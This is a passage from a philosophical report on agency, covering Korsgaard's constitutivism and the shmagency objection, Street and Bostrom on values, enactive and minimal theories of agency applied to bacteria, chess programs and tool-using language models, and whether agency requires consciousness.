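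Two demands follow from step 2. First, to be the *cause* of an end, you must take some means to it, so a woman who has decided to get fit has to do some exercise. This is Kant's "hypothetical imperative". Second, *you* must be the cause, so the exercise must be the woman's own doing. Step 3 covers what that involves. If a Canadian pundit demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, he speaks only for himself, but if the foreign minister demands it, the demand is Canada's, because the country's constitution gives her that role. Korsgaard thinks that a person also has a constitution, in which desires make proposals and reason approves or rejects them. In an earlier essay, *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, Korsgaard (2008) contrasts this with David Hume's picture of reason and passion as forces that fight for control. If Hume's picture were right, she thinks, a person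 would be the place where the fight happened and would not do anything herself.

Step 4 rules out what Korsgaard calls "particularistic willing", which means acting on a desire with no implication for any other case. Someone who did this would have no principle to identify with, only the desire of the moment. She would be a "mere heap" of impulses, so there would be no agent to do the willing.

Garnett doubts this, and borrows a case from Frankfurt. A mother has concluded that she ought to give up her child for adoption, but she cannot bring herself to sign the papers, and she sides with her desire to keep the child. She has not changed her mind about the reasons. Nor does she think that other mothers should do the same, or that she would do the same with another child. Yet keeping the child is something she does, rather than something that merely happens to her.

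Korsgaard might say that the mother can only point at her desire and think "I am the one who acts on that", which amounts to "I am the one who acts on the desire I am acting on". Garnett replies that the mother knows what sort of desire it is. A small child can know that his blanket is a blanket and still want only that one. Korsgaard might also say that the mother has stopped reflecting too soon, and would see her desire as one more force inside her if she stepped back again. But she could step back from a principle too. People stop reflecting somewhere, and Korsgaard has not shown that they must stop at a principle.

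Even if step 4 is sound, an agent can meet its requirement without caring about anyone else. Korsgaard accepts that a man who always does whatever he most feels like doing, simply because he feels like it, has a universal principle. So does a man who always does whatever will make him more powerful.

### From unity to morality

The move in step 5 from having a principle to being bound by morality is the most disputed part of the argument. Korsgaard agrees that it needs its own proof. In *How We Can Be Free* (2024), she says that Kant's remaining task was to prove the connection between morality and autonomy, which is governing oneself by one's own principles.

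*Self-Constitution* illustrates the difficulty with an example. You and I want the same object, and I think I have a reason to shoot you to get it. Since my principle is universal, I must admit that you have a reason to shoot me. I can admit this and still try to shoot first. To get from universal principles to morality, Korsgaard has to show that reasons are "public", meaning that your reasons have some force for me too.

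Korsgaard argues that a person who treated reasons as private could not remain one agent over time. Her main example comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, plans to give his estates to the peasants when he inherits them. He expects to grow more conservative with age, so he signs a contract now that only his wife can cancel, and makes her promise not to cancel it even if he begs her to. Korsgaard says he treats his later self's reasons as obstacles, and so is at war with himself. To be one agent throughout his life, he would have to let the reasons of his past and future selves count for him now. Such reasons can pass from one self to another, which she thinks makes them public.

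Garnett changes the story so that the young man believes every nobleman has a reason to look after his *own* serfs. This reason is private, because it doesn't give him a reason to care about other noblemen's serfs or give them a reason to care about his. But it applies to him in old age as much as in youth, so he can judge that his older self will be acting badly if he keeps the land. He doesn't need public reasons to have a standard that covers his whole life. Public reasons would not always prevent conflict with a future self either. A kind and honest woman who learned that a disease would make her cruel might lock away her money to protect her family from the person she would become.

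Korsgaard's notion of unity raises a further problem. At first, she counts a person as unified if the person has any principle of choice at all. Later, she needs some principles to unify a person better than others do, because she has to explain how people can act badly. If following the moral law is part of acting, wicked actions may seem impossible. Korsgaard answers that a bad action is defective but still an action, just as a house with a leaking roof is a bad house but still a house. On her account, bad people are less unified than good people but unified enough to act.

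Korsgaard's best example is a student called Jeremy, who sits down to revise for an exam but feels restless and goes for a walk. He stops at a bookshop to look for a book, but before he finds it, a friend invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without drinking the beer, in too much pain to study. Jeremy does seem disunified. Korsgaard, following Plato, thinks a tyrant is even less unified. But a tyrant may pursue power for forty years without distraction. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, makes a similar point about evil plans, which can take careful thought and considerable self-control.

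Korsgaard could insist that the tyrant lacks unity in some deeper sense, but then she would have to show that agency requires that kind of unity. Garnett points out that constitutions such as that of the United States deliberately divide power between institutions, and nobody thinks this makes them defective. Millgram (2013) goes further and rejects the usual assumption that agents are unified.

Pauer-Studer proposes that the categorical imperative is part of being a *moral* agent, but not part of being an agent. She compares morality to basketball. A player who commits a foul is still playing, but one who ignores all the rules eventually stops counting as a player, even though he can still run. Someone who rejected morality altogether would likewise lose her standing as a moral agent, but she could still plan a robbery. Her proposal fits the tyrant better than Korsgaard's account does.

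### Shmagents

The philosopher David Enoch argued in 2006 that constitutivism would fail even if someone could derive morality from agency. He imagined a being that does nearly everything agents do but lacks the aim that constitutivists say is part of acting. On Korsgaard's account, that aim is to constitute oneself as a unified agent, so a being without it doesn't, strictly speaking, act. When told this, the being replies that it is "perfectly happy being a shmagent" and asks why it should want to be an agent.

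A comparison with chess gives the reply some support. A bishop must move diagonally, but this rule gives you no reason to move anything diagonally unless you have a reason to play chess. If agency is like chess, its rules bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and that reason would have to come from outside the rules.

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that you can stop playing chess and wonder whether to play again, but wondering what to do is already an exercise of agency. So is playing any other game. Even someone deciding whether to take a pill that will knock her out is weighing reasons. Enoch had suggested that a shmagent might just go through the motions of agency, as a prisoner might play chess at gunpoint. Ferrero answers that the prisoner can pretend to play chess without really playing, but pretending to be an agent is itself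 an exercise of agency. So a shmagent who argues with us is an agent, and one who doesn't argue poses no challenge.

Enoch's *Shmagency Revisited* (2010) gives two answers, and Leffler's *New Shmagency Worries* (2019) discusses both. The first is that being unable to help doing something doesn't mean we should do it. A compulsive gambler may be unable to stop caring about the next race, but this doesn't show that he ought to care. The second is that the shmagent stands for a problem we have ourselves and was never meant to be a real opponent. If a philosopher published a paper arguing that writing papers corrupts the mind, we could accuse her of hypocrisy, but we would still have to find out whether she was right.

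Leffler thinks Ferrero's argument can withstand both answers, because Ferrero uses the inescapability of agency only to show that nobody can ask the shmagent's question from outside agency. Why the norms of agency have authority over agents is a separate question. Other defenders of constitutivism concede more. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, accepts that agency is escapable but denies that anyone can ask for reasons from a standpoint outside it. Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents.

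These replies may well rescue constitutivism as a theory of why reasons have authority over *us*, but they give much less support to the bounded view, which needs all possible agents to share our norms. Ferrero grants that there can be beings completely indifferent to the standards of agency. He also means a demanding kind of agency, which includes asking for and giving reasons. In this report's terms, he argues that rational agents cannot step outside rational agency to question it. The ice creature never questions anything, so this argument does not apply to it.

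Ferrero might say that such beings would have little in common with agents, and that one reciting the shmagent's speech would be like a parrot repeating words. Leffler's imaginary Martians are meant to show otherwise. They are intelligent, know a great deal, and behave according to their beliefs and desires. When a Martian wonders what to do, it weighs the relevant facts and reaches a conclusion without using any universal principles. On Korsgaard's theory the Martians are not agents and have no reasons, but they seem to have reasons just as we do.

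Korsgaard could answer that anyone who really weighs facts against each other is already using a principle, so Leffler has described something impossible. That may be so, but this is step 4 again, and a principle such as "avoid pain" would satisfy it. She could also decline to call the Martians agents, but then the claim that the moral law binds every agent would be true partly because she had reserved the word "agent" for beings it binds.

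She already allows that some agents are not bound by it. Leffler reports that she thinks animals act too, guided by instincts as we are by principles. Evan Tiffany, another critic of constitutivism, argues that inescapable agency may be too thin to support demanding norms. Leffler objects that constitutivists can treat animal agency as a different kind with different commitments. This is a fair defence, but a philosopher who adopts it no longer claims that *every* agent is subject to morality.

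### What if the bees had a conscience?

Sharon Street, an American philosopher, agrees with Korsgaard that no reasons exist independently of agents and their attitudes. But she thinks that an agent's reasons depend on what that agent already values. If a man loves his daughter, he has reasons to protect her. He can be wrong about his reasons, for instance if he has bad information or his values conflict, but such mistakes can be corrected only by appeal to the facts together with his other values. He did not choose his starting values, which came from evolution, his upbringing and some luck, and another creature could have started with very different ones.

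Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people had grown up in the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. If one of these women reflects carefully and her values fit together, Street would say that she has made no mistake in her reasoning and may have most reason to kill her brother, although we would still have every reason to stop her.

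The women in Darwin's bee example have a conscience and a sense of duty, so they do not show that an agent could lack moral norms altogether. They suggest only that the content of those norms could differ from ours. A Kantian will also say that the women are wrong about their duty, just as people have been wrong about slavery. The philosopher Allan Gibbard's "ideally coherent Caligula" is a better case for the claim that an agent could lack moral norms. This emperor wants above all to make others suffer, and none of his other values conflict with that aim. If he can plan, reconsider and carry out his plans, then he is an agent, and it is hard to find the mistake in his reasoning.

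In her earlier work, Korsgaard offered an argument that would apply to both. Whatever you value, you value it because of some idea of who you are, such as being a mother or a soldier. The reason to live up to any such idea is that you are a reflective being who needs reasons in order to live. So you must value your own humanity, and therefore everyone's. Street objects that this asks an agent to step back from *all* her values at once and then decide whether to value anything. By then she has set aside every standard she could use to answer. If she keeps some of her values, her answer will depend on which ones. Street seems to have the better argument. Even if Caligula had to value his own power to choose, he could value it because it was his, much as people are fond of their own children, without valuing anyone else's.

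The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a parallel claim about artificial agents. His "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A machine far more intelligent than any human could therefore have making paperclips as its only final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality", so a Kantian could accept his thesis and add that such a machine is not fully rational.

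Kant believed something similar. In a passage that Korsgaard quotes, he imagines the most rational being in the world working out how to satisfy as many of its inclinations as possible without ever suspecting that the moral law exists. Korsgaard thinks Kant was mistaken. She argues that the being, in following the hypothetical imperative, must *will* its ends, because merely *desiring* an end gives nobody a reason to take the means. Willing an end requires the being to govern itself by principles. But this shows only that the being must have principles of its own, and she said that the connection between such principles and morality still needed proof.

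### Norms of success and moral norms

Some norms seem to come with agency. Minimal agency includes the possibility of failure by definition, since a creature for which nothing would count as failure isn't trying to do anything. Philosophers disagree about whether the standard for failure must come from the creature's need to keep itself alive. With intentional agency, the connection is close to Kant's point about means and ends. Someone who says he will climb a mountain but never takes a step towards it when he has the chance probably hasn't decided to climb it.

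But these norms don't by themselves establish what anyone ought to do. In *Constitutivism, Moral*, Ferrero observes that a knife can be excellent as a knife without giving anyone a reason to do anything. If a murderer is about to use it, there may be a very good reason to destroy it. Similarly, a poisoner whose victim recovers has failed by her own standard, and we are glad that she failed. When one of the ice creature's channels collapses short of the vent, the creature has also failed by its own standard, but it does not follow that anyone ought to help it, or even that it ought to try again.

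None of the arguments considered here shows that agency requires *moral* norms. Korsgaard's comes closest, but it doesn't show that an agent who has a principle must have one that gives weight to other people. Most clever agents may still acquire some kind of morality, because most of them have to live with others whom they can neither ignore nor overpower. That would be a fact about social life, so it wouldn't apply to a creature that has always lived alone under the ice.

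## How little does agency require?

Korsgaard starts from human beings who reflect on their desires and asks what other agents must share with them, while other theorists start from the simplest things that seem to do anything. A bacterium in a drop of water with more sugar at one end tends to swim towards the sugar. It can't speak, reflect or promise, but it seems to be doing something, unlike a speck of dust drifting through the same drop. If an agent needs no more than the bacterium has, the ice creature is an agent too.

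### Systems that keep themselves going

Enactive theories explain minds in terms of how a living body acts to maintain itself in its surroundings. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives an influential enactive definition of agency. It draws three conditions from what most definitions in robotics, biology and philosophy have in common: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

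Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If agents also needed an observer to draw their boundaries, the observer would need another observer, and so on. A cell needs no observer, because it makes its own membrane and the chemicals that maintain the membrane.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what happens between it and its environment. This is hard to pin down. We might look for whichever side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. We might look for statistical signs of influence, but a woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who slips off it fall in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for something weaker than causing the whole event. The agent only has to change some of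 the conditions under which it and the environment affect each other. With S for the state of the agent and E for the state of the environment, they write:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

Q stands for all the conditions on the interaction, and p for some that the agent can change. The first two equations are symmetric between agent and environment. The third applies only for a period T, during which the agent's state alters p. When the diver jumps, her muscles change one condition, whether she has ground under her feet, and gravity then makes her fall.

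Normativity means that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease start in her own body, but they serve no goal of hers, so they are not actions. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets a need set by the kitten's own body, but the mother is acting, not the kitten.

The full definition, slightly simplified, is that a system is an agent in a particular kind of interaction with its environment if and only if:

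1. it is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one of the others, supports at least one of the others, and would tend to run down on its own;
2. it depends on conditions in its environment, and its own organisation determines which conditions these are;
3. it alters the constraints on the interaction;
4. these alterations help to maintain some of the processes that make it up.

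Living things that regulate their interactions meet this definition, but other things might too. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three conditions do not include being alive. The processes in the network could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits.

Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the definition, which is that whether something counts as changing a condition or as ordinary interaction often depends on how a scientist chooses to model it. This is awkward because the theory was meant to identify agents without relying on an observer.

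### Functional autonomy

Roden's minimal account also starts from self-maintenance but puts more weight on what a system can get from the world and offer to it. Naomi Nemura (根村, 2023) gives the account in five steps in *ポストヒューマン状況に立ち現れた＜倫理＞*, a Japanese study of Roden's book *Posthuman Life*.

1. Any autonomous system has functions at some time in its history. These are processes that depend on one another and that the system needs in order to exist at that time.
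2. Whatever a function requires is a "value" for that function.
3. When the system produces a function, it selects the values of that function.
4. The system actively gains functions by producing ones that are also of value to other autonomous systems.
5. An autonomous system that selects values and gains functions is functionally autonomous.

Step 1 requires mutual dependence, which keeps the account from applying too widely. A plant depends on sunlight, but the nuclear reactions in the Sun do not depend on the plant, so they are not among its functions. Step 4 covers cases such as clover, which makes nectar that bees can use and gets pollinated in return. Nobody has to intend any of this, and the system needs no idea of itself or its way of life.

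Functional autonomy comes in degrees. In Roden's example, arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy by restricting her movements, while learning a new skill increases it. He also thinks of agents as assemblages, whose parts could be detached and work elsewhere. A virus outside a cell is an inert packet of RNA or DNA, and it gets a metabolism only by joining a cell that has one. An agent's boundary can therefore shift more easily on Roden's account than on the enactive one.

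### The intentional stance

Dennett asks how we can predict a system, not how it stays in existence. We can sometimes use physics, as when we work out where a dropped stone will land. We can also rely on a thing's design, as when we expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven. Or we can take the "intentional stance", which means working out which beliefs and desires a thing ought to have, given its nature and situation, and expecting it to act on them. As Roden states Dennett's condition, something is an agent with reasons if predicting its behaviour *requires* this stance. The theory is neutral about what goes on inside, so Brandom's frogs and maze-running robots pass the test. Brandom objects that this leaves the interpreter's own thoughts unexplained, but we can still use the test to decide which systems count as agents.

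### Four cases

The verdict on the bacterium comes from Barandiaran and colleagues, and Barandiaran has since applied the same conditions to language models. The other verdicts in the table follow from the conditions stated above.

| Case | Barandiaran and colleagues | Roden's functional autonomy | Dennett's intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No: people set its target, and it does nothing to maintain itself | No: it does not produce the processes it needs in order to exist | No, read strictly: its design predicts it just as well |
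| Bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient | Yes: it makes itself, and it swims towards what it needs to go on doing so | Yes: its processes depend on one another, and it exploits its surroundings | Doubtful: a simple mechanism explains its path |
| Chess program | No: its goal comes from outside, and losing does not affect its existence | No: it does not maintain itself | Yes: we predict its moves by assuming it wants to win |
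| Language model acting through software tools | No, though it partly meets the asymmetry condition | Not by itself, but perhaps as part of a larger system | Yes: we predict its steps from its task and what it has read |

The thermostat is clearly ruled out as an agent only if we apply the conditions strictly. It regulates temperature, and it can fail to keep a room at 20 degrees. But whoever turned the dial set that standard, and Barandiaran and colleagues exclude systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside. Dennett was more permissive about thermostats than the table suggests, since he saw no sharp line between them and creatures with real beliefs.

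Barandiaran and colleagues count the bacterium as an agent because sugar sustains its metabolism, and its metabolism affects how it swims. They limit this claim to swimming that depends on metabolism. Some bacteria also swim towards chemicals they cannot digest, which suggests that part of the mechanism works more like a reflex. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to classify reflexes, so even their favourite example may not be a clear case of agency. Dennett's test gives a less certain result because we can predict roughly where a population of bacteria will end up from how they move, without considering what any of them wants. A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims fairly straight, tumbles, and sets off in a new direction, and it tumbles less often when the sugar concentration is rising.

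Nobody could predict a strong chess program's moves by following its calculations by hand, but we can predict some of them by treating the program as a player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are. For example, if its opponent leaves a queen undefended, we can be fairly sure that the program will take it, unless it has found something better. We can make such predictions even though losing a game does not change the program at all.

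The enactive definition counts the bacterium as an agent but not the chess program, and Dennett's does the opposite, so neither theory is just a stricter version of the other. Barandiaran and colleagues think that behaviour alone is weak evidence of agency, and that we need to look at the organisation that produces it. Dennett could answer that we attribute beliefs to our neighbours without looking inside their heads. I think they are mostly testing for different things. Barandiaran and colleagues are testing for minimal agency, which requires that something is at stake for the system, while Dennett is testing for intentional agency, which requires that the system acts on beliefs and desires.

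### Language models with tools

A language model produces text one small piece at a time by calculating what is likely to come next. Engineers turn one into an "agent" by letting it use other software. It might write a plan for fixing a faulty program, run a test, read the result and revise the plan. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) applies the three conditions of the 2009 definition to such systems.

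They find that the system fails the individuality condition. People build and maintain it, and it is hard to say what counts as the system. Candidates include the text it is working on, the trained network and the hardware, which runs the same way whatever it processes.

A large language model fails the normativity condition because its standards come from training that people designed, and it risks nothing by doing badly. Barandiaran and Almendros add that these models never realise they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them to look for it. This second point is out of date, because developers now train models to check their own reasoning, and a model can correct an error mid-task without human involvement. The first point still holds, because a model that can catch its own errors still has nothing of its own to lose if it misses one.

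Tools help a language model with one of the conditions, asymmetry. Without tools, a model only reacts to its prompt, but a model that writes notes, acts on them and reads the results changes the conditions for its own next step. Barandiaran and Almendros compare language models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and runs his life from notes and photographs. They still conclude that such a system is an automaton, not an agent, and describe it as a library that talks.

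They also admit that a different theory gives the opposite answer. If having a mind consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world, it is hard to deny agency to a model that can infer from a rain forecast that you should take an umbrella. In 2023 the philosopher Luciano Floridi had already called such systems "agency without intelligence".

Gardner and Baulin (2025) make a similar distinction. They call systems built on language models "agentic", because agency inspired their design, and reserve "agential" for fully autonomous systems that produce themselves, which at present are all biological. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, doubt that agency is a property we could find in a system. They think people decide who or what counts as an agent through their dealings with one another, and that the answer can vary with the observer and the legal setting.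 They also point out that a company may gain from persuading the public that its model is an agent, because blame then falls on the model.

That is a good reason to be suspicious of the label, but it does not show that the label is wrong. A company could have the same motive for blaming an employee, who really is an agent. Appealing to what people naturally say has a similar problem. *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine 2026) describes how people keep saying that language models know and want things even when they know that the models have no inner life. Dennett's test does not depend on this habit, though. We may feel that a jammed printer hates us, but the feeling does not help us predict what the printer will do. Supposing that a model wants its code to pass a test, and believes the fault is in a certain file, often helps us predict what it will open next.

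Roden's account gives the least obvious result, which is that a company and its language model may be functionally autonomous *together*, with the model as one of the parts. The model does not maintain its own servers, but the company maintains them because customers find the model useful. The company's work therefore depends on the model, unlike the Sun, which does not depend on the plants that use its light.

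Some philosophers have given up looking for a single threshold. John Symons and Syed Abumusab argued in 2024 that defining agency by necessary and sufficient conditions gets in the way of understanding how language models affect society. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) argues instead that the traditional definitions fail because they model all agency on human agency, and so exclude most animals. The philosopher Leonard Dung has proposed a profile of agency with several dimensions, covering how goal-directed and how autonomous a system is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan, and whether it can act for reasons.

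A profile that rates a system on each dimension of agency describes the hard cases better than a yes or no. A language model with tools can plan a long piece of work that no bacterium could begin, but a bacterium does much more to keep itself alive. Which of them is more of an agent depends on the dimension being compared. Anyone who claims that every mind must be an agent still has to say which dimensions a mind needs, and how much of each.

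### Agency or only self-regulation?

Many philosophers will feel that a theory on which bacteria act is no longer about agency. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell 2025) defends a more demanding concept. An agent in this sense must be able to build a model of the world, use it to compare the likely results of different actions, and reliably choose the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose there is an 80% chance of rain and you are deciding whether to walk to work. You give getting wet a value of −10 and exercise a value of +5, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it doesn't. Its expected utility is (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3, and taking the bus is the better choice if its expected utility is higher. People rarely do this sum, but they often imagine both journeys before they choose, and bacteria presumably don't.

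Adlam and colleagues think that thermostats and cells are "agent-like" only in a broad and metaphorical sense. They mention the biologist Michael Levin, who has argued that even a memory can be an agent, since a traumatic memory may maintain itself despite someone's efforts to suppress it. This conclusion may suggest that self-maintenance is too weak a criterion for agency.

Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that their definition requires much more than persistence or regulation. The thermostat regulates a room but does not meet the definition. The memory probably doesn't meet it either, because the brain cells that sustain it would carry on without it. I am less sure about the memory, though, because Barandiaran and colleagues allow that a network of habits could be an agent. A memory that makes someone avoid certain streets, and so keeps its power to frighten her, is not very different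 from a habit.

Defenders of a minimal concept of agency can also explain what it is for. Any theory of action has to explain the difference between a movement that goes wrong and one that merely happens. A diver who misjudges her jump makes a mistake that a falling rock cannot make. If a bacterium's swimming can fail by the bacterium's own standard, then this part of agency existed long before anyone deliberated. Adlam and colleagues can accept this, because they allow that different fields may need different concepts of agency. They support their own choice partly with experiments in which people felt more in control when their options led to different outcomes. But those experiments measure when people *feel* like agents, which is no guide to whether a bacterium is one.

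The example of a bacterium is a good objection to using theories such as Korsgaard's as accounts of all agency, because it shows that we can reasonably call something simpler agency too. It does not refute Korsgaard's own argument, which is about what follows from choosing between desires.

### Is self-maintenance only a feature of life on Earth?

A different worry is that even these theories require too much. Barandiaran and colleagues use cells as their model of an agent, and cells fall apart unless they keep working. Perhaps they have mistaken a feature of cells for a requirement of all agency, as Kant's followers did with features of people.

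People often act in ways that don't help them survive. A prisoner on hunger strike, for example, refuses the food her metabolism needs. Enactivists reply that people have more than one kind of self to maintain. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a network of habits that sustains itself through action. A philosopher who struggles to finish a paper is preserving her identity as a philosopher, even if she forgets to eat. Similarly, the prisoner may be starving her body to remain the person she has been.

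This reply is plausible for the prisoner, but it doesn't cover every case. Suppose a dying woman writes a letter for her son to open on his wedding day. Writing it may well express who she is, but she wants him to read it years later, and whether she succeeds depends on what happens when she no longer has anything to maintain. She has set this standard of success simply by wanting something. An enactive theorist could say that only a self-maintaining being could have come to want anything. That may be true of every being we know, but it would take a further argument to show that it must be true of all beings.

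Popa (2020) provides part of such an argument in *Artificial Life and ‘Nature’s Purposes’*. She holds that human goals underlie the autonomous behaviour of artificial life forms, whereas we can explain the behaviour of organisms by their evolutionary history. But the bacterium did not choose its need for sugar any more than the chess program chose to play chess. And if chemists built an exact copy of the bacterium to clean up a spill, the copy would have a human purpose and still meet the 2009 definition, which concerns how a system works, not where it came from. A human purpose would not disqualify a machine either. If a program had to earn the money for its computing time, and stopped running when it failed, it would at least come closer to meeting the definition than today's chess programs do.

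It is also somewhat unclear what "maintaining oneself" means. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, finds a problematic ambiguity in how enactive theorists define value and normativity. It is a fact about a bacterium's chemistry that sugar is good for it, but it is a further claim that the bacterium *treats* sugar as good. One possible source of the problem is using "norm" for both, which makes it easy to infer the second from the first without arguing for it.

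Roden came to doubt his own self-maintenance condition. In biology, self-maintenance usually means keeping something fairly constant, such as a boundary or a core temperature. Roden asks why a future agent should have any such fixed limits, and imagines a "hyperplastic" agent that could rebuild any part of itself. This eventually led him to the view that agency has no fixed criteria. Self-maintenance explains how a standard of success could belong to a system that has no beliefs or desires. But no one has shown that it is the only possible source of such standards, and we can accept this without adopting Roden's later view.

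### What minimal agency leaves out

A bacterium can climb a sugar gradient without representing where the sugar is. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the bacterium detects only a series of changes in concentration. A biologist with a microscope sees the cell moving through space towards a source, but the bacterium has no access to its own movements. It has no representation of its surroundings that could be wrong, and so it has nothing like a belief.

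Honeybees seem to have a little more than minimal agency requires. On one proposal, a bee finds its way back to the hive by matching what it sees to a remembered sequence of views, which gives it the order of places but not the distances between them. Other animals also use distances. A mind may well need some of these abilities. If a mind must have states that are about something, as Brentano thought, then a system could be a minimal agent without having a mind.

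Minimal agency also doesn't require comparing alternatives. The bacterium turns when the sugar gets weaker, but it doesn't compare two routes. Adlam and colleagues argue that ready-made responses can't always replace such comparison, because a table of them would have to cover every combination of weather, bus delays and purposes, and would soon be impossibly large. They cite a 2025 proof by Jonathan Richens and colleagues that any system capable of long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect have an accurate predictive model of its environment, regardless of how it was built or trained. So an agent may need representation to do difficult tasks well, even though representation isn't part of what agency is.

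The biologists on the ice moon could test whether the creature uses a model of the ice to choose its route. They have seen it return to a route that worked before, but that would take only a simple kind of memory. They could block that route and open a shorter one through ice that the creature has explored but never used as a way to the vent. If it took the new route without trying the others first, they would have some evidence that it had used such a model.

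## Can agency and experience exist without each other?

If the biologists found that the ice creature uses a model of the ice to get what it wants, they still wouldn't know whether it feels the cold. If they somehow learned that it does, they wouldn't know whether it can do anything about the cold, or even wants to. Agency and phenomenal consciousness occur together in healthy, awake adults, so ordinary life gives us little evidence about whether either could occur alone.

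### Agents as subjects

The philosopher Helen Steward thinks that an agent has to be a subject. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she describes what she takes to be our ordinary concept of an agent. On this concept, an agent can move at least some parts of its body, has at least simple mental states such as wanting and perceiving, is a centre of some form of subjectivity, and settles certain matters about how its body moves. Much of the book is about the last condition.

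To settle a matter, in Steward's sense, is to resolve a question that was open until then. A cat on a wall might jump down or stay where it is. If last week's state of the universe and the laws of nature had already determined that the cat would jump, the cat settled nothing. Steward concludes that agency is incompatible with determinism and, because some animals do move themselves, that determinism is false. Buckareff (2013) explains in *Helen Steward, A Metaphysics for Freedom* that the cat doesn't need a rich set of options, only the power to refrain from jumping.

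Settling an outcome takes more than the outcome being open beforehand. Whether a radium atom will decay may be open until the last moment, but the atom does not settle this in the way a cat settles whether to jump. Steward thinks the whole animal must make the difference, and she defends the idea that an animal can affect processes in its own nerve cells. This power might come from the way the animal's parts fit together, and it would take a further argument to show that anything with such a power must have experiences.

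Steward relies heavily on a concept of agency that she thinks everyone shares and that children acquire early, when they learn to tell animate things from inanimate ones. Antony Eagle, in *AJP Book Note*, doubts that there is a single such concept. He also points out that people were once right that animals are well adapted but wrong to think that this required a designer. He is arguing against Steward's claim about determinism, but the point applies equally to subjectivity. Children may be right about which things are agents and still be wrong to assume that all of them have feelings.

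On Steward's view, an agent need not be conscious of everything it does. She argues that we do much of what we do on purpose without the beliefs or intentions that the standard theory of action requires. Buckareff replies that when he typed the letter "r" in the middle of a sentence, he may not have intended to type that letter, but he intended to type, and this intention guided his fingers. On either account, a conscious being can act without thinking about each movement.

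### Thought that depends on experience

Another argument for the same conclusion starts from the premise that intentional agency requires beliefs and desires. If only conscious beings can have them, there is no intentional agency without experience.

The American philosopher John Searle argued in 1990 that unconscious mental states are genuine only if they could become conscious. A man who has never heard of hydrogen can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, though he would reach for the same glass in either case. Searle thought that facts about behaviour and nerve cells could not establish which he wants, and that the difference lies in how things seem, or could seem, to the man.

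In 2002, Terence Horgan and John Tienson defended a related theory, called "phenomenal intentionality", on which the basic way for a thought to be about something is through experience. The theory offers an answer to the puzzle about quus. The pupil's past sums fit both addition and quus, but perhaps she is adding because she consciously has addition in mind. Kripke had already rejected an answer of this kind. Even if a special feeling accompanied every thought about addition, it is hard to see how the feeling could make 67 the right answer for 60 and 7, and 5 the wrong one. Defenders of the theory can say that conscious thought is very different from a feeling that happens to accompany a sum. They may be right, but then they must explain how an experience can make one answer right and another wrong in cases the pupil has never considered.

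Galen Strawson (the son of P. F. Strawson, discussed earlier) also uses experience as the test of whether something is mental in *Mental Reality* (1994). He imagines several things that sort circles from squares. The simplest is a box with a round hole and a square hole, sized so that each shape falls only through its own. Another uses electronic signals from a sensor arm. The most sophisticated is a living thing that sorts shapes at a distance by the light they reflect but has no experiences. Most of us would say that a person uses a mental ability to sort shapes and that the box does not. Strawson doubts that any principle could correctly classify all the cases in between.

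Strawson holds that only a being capable of experience can have mental properties, though he admits, "I am expounding an intuition, not offering an argument." He also describes the opposing view fairly. A desert ant that has wandered in search of food can walk straight back to its nest in the dark, as if it had done some trigonometry. Some theorists place whatever guides the ant on the same continuum as human thought, whether or not the ant feels anything. By Strawson's definition, an agent without experience has no mind, but that doesn't rule out such an agent.

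Brizio and Tirassa (2016), in *Biological Agency*, go further and claim that agency can be understood only from the first person. They do not expect any argument to convert their opponents, so they develop the view instead of defending it. A main idea is that every organism has a "subjective" environment, because its makeup determines what counts as food or danger for it. Radiation may kill an animal without being part of its environment in this sense. A bacterium also has such an environment, since sugar matters to it and most other things do not. An environment can therefore be subjective in their sense without anyone experiencing it.

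### Choice without consciousness

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps agency and experience apart on purpose. Christian List, a philosopher in Munich, holds that something has free will if it meets three conditions:

1. It is an intentional agent.
2. It has alternative courses of action to choose from.
3. Its intentions and other such states are what make the difference to what it does.

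He illustrates the third condition with a committee vote in which he raises his arm because he intends to vote yes. Without that intention he would not have raised his arm, and with it he would also have done so in slightly different circumstances.

None of these conditions mentions experience. List thinks a "philosophical zombie", an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing, could meet all three. He also thinks something could have experiences without making any choices. In his view, if humans and other complex animals have both free will and consciousness, that is a contingent fact, like the fact that most feathered animals can fly.

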